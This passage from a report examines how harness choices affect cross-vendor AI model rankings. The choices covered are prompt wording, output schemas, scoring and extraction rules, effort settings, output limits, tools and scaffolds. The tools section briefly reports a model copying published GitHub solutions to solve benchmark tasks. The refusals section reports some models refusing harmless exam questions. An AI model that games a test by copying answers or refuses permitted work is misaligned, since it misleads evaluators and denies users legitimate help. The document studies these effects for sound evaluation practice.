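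Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.68, so about 84% of model pairs kept their order, but individual models moved by up to seven places. The fifteen models' scores spanned 0.242, which put neighbouring models only 0.017 apart on average, half the amount a score typically changed when the prompt changed. Models in the middle of the ranking were even closer together and easily overtook one another, while the top and bottom groups stayed apart under all three prompts.

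Whether two models swap places depends on the gap between their average scores and on how differently they react to the wording. Suppose A leads B by *G* on average, and a particular wording changes that lead by *d*. A's lead on that wording is *G + d*, so the order flips only when *d* is negative and larger in size than *G*. In the seating example, *G* is 4 and *d* is 2, 4 and −6, so only the third wording puts B ahead. A wording that helps both models equally leaves *d* at zero and can't change the order, however much it raises their scores. Models with close scores therefore swap places often, and models with widely separated scores hardly ever do, as both studies found.

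The 14% would be higher in a comparison of flagship models. Dalerci and colleagues deliberately included models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, which widened the spread between models. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored within 4.4 points of one another on Humanity's First Exam, so an effect of a few points matters far more among them. Summarising also differs from answering questions with a fixed answer key, and the three prompts differed in how much they required.

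Romanou and colleagues also attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to their alterations. That figure is hard to compare with MÖVE's 14%, because it describes variation in one model's right and wrong answers across questions and alterations, while MÖVE's is a shift in scores relative to the distance between models. They ran each altered question only once, so ordinary randomness in the answers also inflates their figure. Some apparent effects of wording may come from scoring code that misses correct answers in an unexpected format. Even reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can shift scores.

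### When the same prompt does not arrive

Models may receive different prompts even when a tester plans to send identical ones. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when five commercial models choose to search the web. They meant to give every model the same system prompt and, when a search tool was available, a sentence discouraging needless searches. When they later audited their code, they found that GPT-5 mini had received neither. Its request contained only the question, the options and a sentence about JSON formatting. Grok 4 Fast received the system prompt, but when search was available it also received a stray sentence about extracting "invoice data into JSON".

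The prompts also differed because the harness appended a stricter instruction to reply only in JSON when it retried a badly formatted answer. Models that made more formatting mistakes therefore got the changed prompt more often.

Nobody knows how much this changed the results. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched at almost the same rates, on 90–92% of the questions about recent news and 1% of the general-knowledge questions. But GPT-5 mini's prompt didn't tell it to limit its searches, and it might have searched less with the intended prompt. The team had not stored the raw replies, so they also could not check whether their code detected searches correctly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the code recorded a search on every question, whether or not one took place.

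A good log would have exposed the prompt errors on the first day. The harness should save each request at the last moment before sending it, after the vendor's software library has put it together. Saving the template is not enough, since the template shows only what the tester meant to send. A useful record for each trial contains:

- the complete request, including the system prompt, question, output schema, tools, settings and model name, but without the secret access key
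- the item, wording and trial numbers, the time, and whether this was a retry
- the complete raw reply, before any code extracts the answer

Vendors use different request formats, so comparing whole requests would flag many harmless differences. A script can instead extract the text meant for the model and compute its hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one character does. In a test with identical prompts, the hashes for the same item and wording should match across all vendors. Before the full test, the tester should also send one item to each model and read the logged requests side by side. This takes a few minutes and would have revealed both the missing system prompt and the invoice sentence.

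The log doesn't include text that a vendor adds after the request arrives, and it isn't proof that the model received everything sent. A simple way to check whether the system prompt reaches the model is to include a code word in the system prompt of a trial request and ask the model to repeat the word.

### The output schema is part of the prompt

Many testers use an output schema, a formal description of the fields that an answer must contain, so that their scoring code can read every reply. Each field can carry a description in ordinary words. For the seating puzzle, the entry for the first seat might look like this:

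`"1": {"type": "string", "description": "Person in the leftmost seat"}`

The description above works as an instruction because it specifies which end of the row the model should count from, though programmers often treat such descriptions only as notes about format.

In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) measured how much these descriptions matter. The task was to sort 48 short workplace messages into four types, according to whether the conclusion or the reason came first and whether either was missing. Lin gave the types made-up names such as "tomil" and "varek", so models needed the definitions to do well. Without definitions, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

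Lin then moved the same definitions between the system prompt, the user's message and the schema. The test covered six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them at two reasoning settings, which made ten configurations. Each ran five times in every condition, with the messages in a new order each time. In a further condition, the system prompt had the right definitions while the schema had them attached to the wrong labels. In another, the definitions were in the schema and the model had to fill in a reasoning field before giving its label. These are the accuracies, in percent, with the vendors' reasoning settings off:

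| Model | Definitions in system prompt | Definitions in schema | Right in system prompt, wrong in schema | In schema, with reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 77.1 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | – |

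Moving the definitions can reverse a comparison between vendors. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the definitions are in the system prompt but lose to it when they are in the schema. The reversal depends on very few messages, though. Sonnet's 5.8-point lead over GPT-4.1 with the definitions in the schema amounts to fewer than three of the 48 messages. Repeating the test five times makes the scores on these messages more precise, but it doesn't show how the models would do on others.

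The effect of contradictory definitions is much clearer. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below guessing, so it was mostly following the schema. GPT-5.5 scored 100% wherever the definitions appeared, but lost 27 points when the schema contradicted the system prompt, while GPT-5.4 lost none. An outdated description left in a schema could therefore lower one model's score by about a quarter and not affect another's. Lin's contradictions were as strong as possible, and milder ones may lower scores less.

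The reasoning field raised scores by 15 to 24 points in every configuration Lin tested. Even with the vendor's own reasoning setting on, the field raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 81.7% to 99.2%. Lin's main experiments used only a task with one label to fill in. In extra experiments with several fields, Lin found no reliable effect of placement.

For a comparison across vendors, it is safest to put the task's rules in the system prompt, because none of Lin's models did much worse with them there than in the schema. The schema descriptions should be short, identical for every model and consistent with those rules. If the schema has a reasoning field, it should come before the answer and every model should get it. A seating task that requires working before the four names is a different test from one that requires only the names.

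## How can the scoring rule decide who wins?

A model can solve a puzzle and still get no mark if the scoring program fails to find the answer in the reply or to recognise it as correct. Models from different vendors present their answers differently, so the same scoring rule can reject a much larger share of one model's correct answers than another's. This can change the ranking, which would stay the same if every model lost the same share of marks.

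### From raw reply to score

The scoring code first *extracts* the answer from the reply. It then *normalises* the answer, which means removing differences that don't matter, and *matches* it against the key or asks another model to judge it. The code also needs a rule for replies with no answer in them. A model that solved the seating puzzle (Dev, Ana, Ben, Chloe) could lose the mark at any of these points:

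| Step | Reply (invented example) | Why the code marks it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting | The right JSON, inside a block formatted as computer code | The code expects the reply to start with a curly bracket |
| Normalising | `{"1": "dev", "2": "ana", "3": "ben", "4": "chloe"}` | The code treats "dev" and "Dev" as different names |
| Matching | `{"Dev": 1, "Ana": 2, "Ben": 3, "Chloe": 4}` | The code looks up seat "1" and finds nothing |
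| No answer | Reasoning that reaches the right order, then stops at the output limit | The code finds no JSON |

In one experiment in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave each of three models 540 planning tasks and required answers in JSON. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 501 of its 540 first replies inside code fences, the marks that tell a chat app to display text as code. The parser that read the JSON did not accept fences, so those tasks ended at that point. Gemini completed 1.1% of the tasks, compared with 75.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 99.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

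The parser accepted 74 Gemini replies in the whole experiment, and all 74 were correct. That doesn't prove the rejected replies were correct too, but the 1.1% clearly measures formatting almost entirely. In the same paper's main experiment, the parser accepted code fences, and Gemini did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

A strict parser can still be the right choice. If code fences would crash a company's own software, the company needs to know which models add them. But a tester who wants to compare reasoning should strip the fences, and one who cares about both reasoning and formatting should report two scores.

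Extraction is harder when the answer is in ordinary prose, because a reply may mention several candidates. Code that takes the first one may pick a seating the model later rejects, and code that takes the last may pick an alternative added as an afterthought. Vendors' models seem to differ in how often they hedge. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 examine failed answers on Humanity's First Exam, it found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the cases from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. With a Gemini judge, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so it's unclear whether Anthropic's models also hedge more when they are right.

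Normalising can be too weak to match equivalent answers. In an example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the key is "50 years" and the reply is "Fifty years". A common scoring method based on word overlap gives this reply half marks, because only one of the two words matches. The judge in Humanity's First Exam had instructions to treat "ten" as equal to "10", 180 minutes as equal to 3 hours, and "(B)" as equal to "B". Numerical answers also need a rounding rule.

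Matching against a key can mark correct answers wrong when a question has more than one. Li and colleagues' checker had this problem on some tasks, where it accepted only one stored solution. The seating puzzle avoids it because only one order fits the clues. For a puzzle with several solutions, the code should test the answer against the clues instead of the key.

### How much of the answer has to be right?

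Many structured tasks require an answer with several parts. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, every model's score fell by at least 40 points when all parts had to be correct.

The tasks include choosing an apartment for a group of people and finding a time for a meeting. Some can be solved immediately, while others lack information or set requirements that no option meets. The model has to choose whether to act, ask about a missing preference, ask which goal the group wants to pursue, or relax a requirement. It must also state the option it chose, the question to ask, or the smallest permitted change and the choice it makes possible.

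*Accuracy* here is the share of replies with the right decision. *Fully correct* is the share with the right decision and details that pass a fixed program's checks. Write *dᵢ* = 1 if the decision in reply *i* is right and *vᵢ* = 1 if the details pass, with 0 otherwise. For *N* replies:

```
accuracy      = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N
fully correct = (d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + … + d_N v_N) / N
```

These are the scores on 4,320 tasks:

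| Model | Accuracy | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 31.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.5% | 32.5% |

The stricter measure swaps first place with second and third with fourth, both by narrow margins. Gemini leads GPT-6 Astra on that measure by 19 tasks out of 4,320, and Li and colleagues caution that they did not run the models under identical conditions.

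The size of the drop is more revealing than the swaps. On the 720 tasks that called for relaxing a requirement, GPT-6 Astra always made the right decision but failed the check on the details because it left one required field empty. In some of the replies that Li and colleagues inspected, the model had put the missing choice in a different field, and the prompt had not consistently specified where it belonged.

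Li and colleagues then repeated half the tasks with instructions that described every field. The fully correct score rose from 50.8% to 94.4% for GPT-6 Astra, from 50.8% to 95.8% for Gemini and from 32.2% to 87.1% for Claude. So with the original prompt, the stricter measure mostly tested whether a model guessed the format the checker required. Accuracy also rose by 2 to 5 points, and Gemini moved from just behind GPT-6 Astra to just ahead of it.

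Two common safeguards would have missed this problem. A check for broken formatting would have found nothing, because all of GPT-6 Astra's replies in the repeated tasks were valid JSON with both the original and new prompts. Li and colleagues had also confirmed that the checker accepted a reference answer for every task, but those answers were already in the expected format. Reading a few dozen rejected replies from each model is a better safeguard, especially where a model gets the main decision right and fails on the rest.

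### Twelve models and 26 ways to test them

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) makes the broadest case that the testing method determines which model wins. The study gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 four-option multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations. The models have 3 to 70 billion parameters and come from four families: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral.

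In 24 of the configurations, which combine four prompt formats with six orders of the options, the model writes a short reply and the code looks for a letter or digit in it. The other two use *likelihood scoring* instead of a written reply. The code calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. It averages the probability over the tokens so that long options aren't at a disadvantage.

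Four different models came first in at least one configuration:

| Configuration | Number | Winner | Winner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options labelled "A." | 6 | Gemma 4 31B | 87–89% |
| Options labelled "(A)" | 6 | Gemma 4 31B | 81–82% |
| Options labelled "1." | 6 | Qwen3 14B | 60–63% |
| Options labelled "A)", with a longer instruction | 6 | Gemma 4 31B (4), Qwen3 14B (2) | 74–75% |
| Likelihood scoring | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B (1), Mixtral 8x7B (1) | 61% |

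The last two wins are much less secure than the others because, as Parupudi points out, Llama won by one question and Mixtral by three. Still, Mixtral's place near the top under likelihood scoring is remarkable, since it ranks 11th of 12 in the reference configuration (labels like "A.", options in their original order, and a written reply).

Parupudi also compared the three choices by counting the questions that a model got right under every variant of one choice, with the other two held at the reference. On average, models got 60% of the questions right under every option order, 40% under every prompt format, and only 31% under every scoring method. Scoring had the largest effect even though it had only three variants, compared with four and six for the other choices.

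Some of the damage in that comparison may come from a change in the prompt as well as the scoring rule. The prompts for likelihood scoring contain the question but not the list of options, and a question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" makes little sense without the options.

Likelihood scoring is also seldom possible with closed chat models, because their vendors rarely let testers see the probability a model assigns to a supplied text, so a comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally has to rely on written replies. Without the two likelihood configurations, Parupudi's study has two winners instead of four and can no longer show that the scoring method matters most.

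The result for written replies is still strong. Changing the labels from "A." to "1." moved first place from Gemma 4 31B to Qwen3 14B in all six orders of the options, and the winner always led by at least 91 questions. But the study doesn't establish whether the models chose different options or the code failed to read their answers. Replies could be at most eight tokens long, so a model that began with "Based on the information given" would have run out of space before giving its answer. The code also capitalised each reply before looking for a lone letter from A to D, so the word "a" could count as option A. Parupudi recorded how often the code found no answer, but the paper counts those replies as wrong and doesn't report them separately.

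The paper claims that the order of neighbouring models is "manufactured". To test this, Parupudi kept only the questions on which both models in a pair were stable, meaning that each was right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. This left between 72 and 336 of the 3,679 questions, depending on the pair. On those questions, the two models had identical results in five of the 11 neighbouring pairs, differed on a single question in four, and had differences that cancelled out in the other two. Parupudi concludes that a model's lead over its neighbour comes almost entirely from unstable questions.

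This test removes most of the questions that could show a difference. Suppose model A gets a question right in 25 of 26 configurations and model B gets it right in only one. The question clearly separates the models, but the test drops it because both models' results vary across configurations. A question can count in A's favour only if A gets it right in all 26 configurations and B gets it wrong in all 26. Even a model guessing independently at random among four options would have only a 0.75^26 chance, or about 0.06%, of being wrong every time.

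Mixtral 8x7B leads Llama 3.2 3B by 8.2 points in the study's reference configuration and doesn't fall behind it in any of the other 25. The paper still counts this order as manufactured because the two models tie on their stable questions. Counting the configurations that reverse an order is more informative. Gemma 4 12B is just ahead of Qwen3 14B in the reference configuration but behind it in 21 of the 26, so their order does depend on the method.

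### Does rigid scoring explain prompt sensitivity?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the replies with each benchmark's usual rigid method, where one existed, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged each reply against the reference answer.

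On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% across the 12 prompts under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. The models' ranking also varied less between prompts with the judge. The next table gives the average rank correlation between prompts, where 1 means that the order never changed.

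| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows cover only the four open models, because the rigid method for multiple-choice questions was likelihood scoring. In those rows, Hua and colleagues compared scoring the probabilities of the options with scoring a written reply, so the improvement doesn't show how often ordinary extraction code misreads correct replies, or how rigid scoring would affect the results of the closed models that most buyers are comparing.

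On MATH, the rigid method simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so 2/4 matches 1/2. The models' ranking was as stable with this code as with the judge. Testers whose tasks have answers in a fixed form may therefore not need a judge, as long as their code recognizes different ways of writing the same answer.

Better scoring didn't eliminate the effect of wording. With the judge, the correlation on GPQA Diamond was only 0.50, so the order of the four open models still changed considerably. Three students also marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts, using one model per benchmark. The answer was consistently right or consistently wrong for just 52% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, compared with 73% over all six benchmarks. Wording therefore changes individual answers, but the changes largely cancel out in a model's average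 score.

### When another model does the marking

A judge model can recognise a correct seating order in a sentence, a list or a table without separate code for each format. Hua and colleagues told their judge to ignore explanations and not to answer the question. Without the second instruction, a judge might grade answers against its own solution and, if that solution is wrong, reward models that make the same mistake.

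Testers also worry that a judge will favour models from its own vendor, whose style of answering may resemble its own. The natural check is to repeat the marking with a judge from another vendor. Hua and colleagues did this on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o mini as the second judge:

| Model being marked | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.1% | 95.9% |
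| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 93.7% |

These results show no sign of favouritism. The Gemini judge gave its own vendor's model slightly lower scores than the OpenAI judge did, and the models ranked in the same order under both judges. But style has little effect on how multiple-choice answers are scored, so this is weak evidence about longer answers.

Judging is less certain when answers are free text. Hua and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and the students with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 over all the benchmarks but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the answers are short phrases about a story. The students' agreement with one another on NarrativeQA was similarly low (0.69, on a similar scale), so it is unclear how some of those answers should be marked.

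The second judge in Humanity's First Exam saw only rejected answers. A fuller check would have both judges mark every reply without seeing which model wrote it. The tester could then compare the gap between vendors under each judge. If OpenAI's model leads Google's by 3 points with an OpenAI judge and by 1 point with a Google judge, changing the judge shifts the gap by 2 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. A person should settle the disagreements and also read a sample of the replies on which the judges agree, since both judges can make the same mistake.

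### Refusals and cut-off replies

Refusals, cut-off replies and failed connections leave no answer to mark. The tester can count these trials as wrong, leave them out, or count them as correct to find the highest score the model could have had.

Li and colleagues scored gpt-oss-120B in three ways, after it hit its output limit on 185 of 8,640 tasks. Its accuracy was 83.5% with those replies counted as wrong, 85.3% with them left out and 85.6% with them all counted as correct. Leaving them out gives the model an easier test than its competitors had, because 149 of the 185 were on the largest size of task. The choice didn't affect the model's rank, because on the tasks that all four models attempted, even its highest possible accuracy (85.7%) was below Claude Sonnet 5's 87.2%.

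The same choice did affect the ranking in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues counted all such trials as failures, on the grounds that a model shouldn't refuse harmless, basic questions. They then recalculated family pass^4, the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16, with every refusal, cut-off reply and harness error counted as correct. Three neighbouring pairs swapped places:

| Model that moved up | Score before | Score after | Model it overtook |
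|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 76.9% | GPT-6.1 Terra (76.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% | 70.0% | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (68.9%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 41.6% | 45.6% | Gemini 3.6 Flash (44.7%) |

Counting missing answers as correct moved three models up, all of them Anthropic's, because only Anthropic's models refused and its smaller models reached the output limit most often. No OpenAI score rose by as much as 0.1 points. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of its trials, but its score rose from 63.0% to 67.4% because a single refusal spoils a run of 16.

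The new leads are only about half a point to one point, far smaller than the scores' margins of error of 7 or 8 points. The recalculation is also generous, since some of the missing answers would have been wrong. The tester should still report refusals and cut-off replies separately for each model, because a company can often fix cut-off replies by raising the output limit but may have no way to stop a vendor's safety system from blocking a harmless question.

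## Which settings can be made equal across vendors, and which cannot?

A tester can give every model the same output limit, effort label and tools, but these settings can affect each model very differently. On Humanity's First Exam, switching all 18 models from their highest tested reasoning effort to low effort moves first place from OpenAI to Google.

### What an effort label controls

Reasoning models work through a problem in text, most of it hidden from the user, before they answer. The effort setting controls how much they reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use labels such as "low" and "high", but no label stands for a fixed amount of reasoning.

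The effort labels control slightly different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI describes effort as guidance on how much the model should think, and its models use fewer tokens on easy questions at every level. At Anthropic, effort controls how many tokens Claude spends on the response. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude also decides for each request whether to think.

Defaults differ too, as do the options for switching reasoning off. The entries for Kimi and GLM come from Tinfoil, a company that hosts open models:

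| Model | Default effort | Can a tester turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | max | No |
| GLM-5.3 | max | No |

These models therefore can't be compared without reasoning. Fixing the number of reasoning tokens doesn't work either, because Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return an error if a request sets a fixed budget, according to Anthropic.

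Software between the tester and the model can also change or drop the effort setting. Docker documents a tool that connects to many vendors' models, in which an unsupported effort value may cause an error, change to a different value or have no effect. The tool currently ignores the setting for xAI's models, so a tester could run Grok at "low" and "high" without realizing that both runs used the same effort. Epoch AI ran into this problem with gpt-oss 120B when one host never received the correct effort value, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Testers could catch most such faults by running a few items at the lowest and highest settings and comparing the reasoning-token counts.

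Reasoning-token counts are useful for comparing a model with itself, but not for comparing vendors, because each vendor has its own tokenizer and its own rules for reporting hidden reasoning. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Neon averaged 787 reported reasoning tokens at low effort, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 204 at "xhigh". Neon may well have reasoned more, but some of the gap could come from differences in counting. Even among Google's Gemini 4 models, the average at "low" ranged from 0 reported tokens for Argon to 787 for Neon.

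### Low effort changes the order

Kelly and colleagues tested every model at low effort and at the highest setting they used. The next table covers the eleven models that scored above 50% at low effort on family pass^4, the chance of getting all 16 trials in a question family right. The ranks are out of all 18 models.

| Model | Low effort | Highest effort tested | Rank at low | Rank at highest |
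|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% | 85.8% | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% | 83.4% | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 70.2% | 68.9% | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 68.7% | 86.9% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67.5% | 79.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5% | 73.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% | 80.5% | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 62.1% | 76.4% | 9 | 8 |
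| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1% | 63.0% | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.7% | 76.6% | 11 | 7 |

GPT-6 Astra loses 2.5 points at low effort, while GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon lose between 18 and 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 loses the most, falling from 67.6% to 35.3%. Neon and Hydrogen score about a point higher at low effort, which is well within the margin of error, so the extra 9,000 reasoning tokens Neon uses per question at higher effort did not measurably improve its score.

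Of the 153 possible pairs of models, 21 change order between the two settings. Many of those pairs were already close. Neon leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 12.5 points at low effort, while Astra leads by 6.6 points at the highest effort. But each score has a margin of error of 4 to 7 points, and even at low effort the two intervals just touch.

A tester who compared models at different effort settings could reach very different conclusions. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort (74.3%) scores about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 at "max" (73.7%), but Astra leads by almost 19 points when both use their highest tested setting.

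The effort setting matters most on questions that resemble structured reasoning tasks. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the exam's 40 families of mathematical and rule-following questions falls from 98.3% to 57.2%, and its rank falls from first to a tie for seventh. On questions about what an image shows, it loses only 6.5 points. Puzzle test results published without the effort setting therefore omit something that can change a score by 40 points.

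### The same output limit can fail one model and not another

With OpenAI's models, the output limit covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, so a model can reach it before writing any of the answer. OpenAI advises reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

Suppose a tester develops the seating test on a model that reasons for about 1,000 tokens and sets the token limit at 4,000. A second model that usually reasons for 5,000 tokens will fail most of the puzzles, even if it would have solved them all with a higher limit. When it reaches the limit before writing its JSON, the harness records a wrong answer without crashing, so the model looks weak in the results table.

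*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a limit on reply length can lower a model's score. Alibaba's small open model Qwen3 4B scored 62.4% on four sets of mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, its score fell to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its replies hit the limit. Even the larger limit was sometimes too small. On one problem, the 8-billion-parameter version correctly worked out 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, but the limit cut it off after "11" as it was stating its answer.

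Asking for brevity in the prompt doesn't make reasoning length equal either. Zeng and colleagues told several commercial models to think for at most 2,048 tokens, but Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 4,945. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1,586 and scored 54.4%, well behind GPT-5.4 Mini's 69.6%. With an allowance of about 8,000 tokens, Gemini scored 88.0%. They didn't retest the other commercial models, so the new order is unknown, but Gemini's original rank clearly depended on the budget.

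A time limit can have the same effect as an output limit. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, a 2025 comparison on abstract visual puzzles, reports repeated timeouts at higher reasoning settings.

Equal output limits are best understood as limits that give every model enough room to finish its reply, which may require different numbers. The tester can set each limit at or near the vendor's maximum and control cost with the reasoning effort setting. OpenAI's interface marks a cut-off reply as "incomplete" and gives the reason, and the harness should save both for every trial. If a model often reaches its limit in a pilot, the tester should raise the limit before the main test, or lower the effort if the limit is already at the vendor's maximum.

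### Tools

Tools that search the web or run code can turn a reasoning task into a different task. Code lets a model try every seating instead of reasoning from the clues, and web access may let it find the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised test of programming on real software projects, reports that one leading model had copied published solutions from the website GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes remained once the team blocked GitHub.

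The simplest way to make tool access equal is to give no model any tools, which suits most structured reasoning tasks. If the task needs tools, the tester can write them once, give every model the same descriptions and run the code on the same machine. If each model uses its vendor's own search or code tool, the test compares the vendors' products, including their search engines.

Models may need different interfaces even to call the tester's own tools. OpenAI has two main interfaces for sending requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can call tools only through the newer one. Many other companies copy the older interface so that customers can switch easily, but using it for every model can lower some models' scores. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on a test of customer-service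 tasks. It is fairer to use the interface each vendor recommends and keep the task and tools the same.

### The software around the model

On long tasks, a model works inside agent software, often called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the task to the model, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results and controls when the run ends. Claude Code is Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and Codex is OpenAI's. Others, such as mini-SWE-agent, work with any vendor's model.

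Results from 2025 made this software look very important. Epoch AI found that changing it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on the related SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

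More recent measurements show smaller effects for strong models. Dan and colleagues ran three open models on 642 programming tasks in each of three scaffolds:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The small spreads don't prove that scaffolds have stopped mattering, because two of the models were so close to 100% that their scores had little room to vary. GLM-5.3 still moves ahead of Kimi K3 in Pi, though by only about four tasks. The scaffold had a much larger effect on Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

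A vendor's own software does not always help its model, either. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a harder programming test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in the shared software, mini-SWE-agent. Both scored lower in their vendors' own software: GPT-5.6 Sol got 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 got 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's lead there amounts to only six of 159 trials (53 tasks, three runs each).

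Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. Either choice is reasonable if the results table names the software beside each model. Dan and colleagues do this by ranking "systems", each a combination of model, effort setting and scaffold. For single-question puzzles, a tester can avoid this choice by using no agent software.

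### Four rules for fairness

No setting makes all models equal in every respect, so the tester has to choose what to hold equal. This choice matters a lot, as an invented example with two models on the seating puzzles shows. Model A costs $10 per million output tokens and generates 200 tokens a second. Model B costs $5 per million and generates 50 a second. The costs exclude the short prompt.

| Model and effort | Tokens per item | Cost per item | Time per item | Accuracy |
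|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 1,000 | 1 cent | 5 s | 80% |
| A, high (default) | 4,000 | 4 cents | 20 s | 90% |
| A, max | 12,000 | 12 cents | 60 s | 94% |
| B, low | 600 | 0.3 cents | 12 s | 76% |
| B, high | 2,000 | 1 cent | 40 s | 86% |
| B, max (default) | 8,000 | 4 cents | 160 s | 92% |

If both models run at "high", A wins by four points. If both may spend one cent per item, B wins by six, because one cent buys high effort from B but only low effort from A. The other rules split as well:

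| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label ("high") | 90% | 86% | A |
| Vendor defaults | 90% | 92% | B |
| Maximum effort | 94% | 92% | A |
| Equal cost (1 cent) | 80% | 86% | B |
| Equal time (up to 20 s) | 90% | 76% | A |

The same-label rule is the weakest of these because the labels have no shared meaning across vendors. Each of the other four can be used to answer a question that someone might have.

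*Vendor defaults* are easy to apply and suit people who never change the settings, but they also reflect each company's choices about price and speed. A tester using current defaults would compare GPT-6.1 Sol at "medium" with Kimi K3.1 Pro at "max".

*Maximum effort* suits a researcher who wants to know the best a model can do, but the highest setting can be hard to identify. Kelly and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol at "xhigh", while OpenAI's *model guidance* lists "max" above it. OpenAI also offers a separate "pro" mode, in which the model does more work at any effort level, and the tester has to decide whether a model in pro mode counts as the same model.

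*Equal cost* suits a company that will run a task thousands of times. Money is a better common unit than tokens, because each vendor's price applies to its own way of counting them. For one item, with prices per million tokens:

```
cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000
```

The output tokens must include hidden reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output. Prices change, so the result needs a date. Reasoning effort can be set to only a few levels, so a tester can't choose an exact cost and may have to estimate accuracy between two levels.

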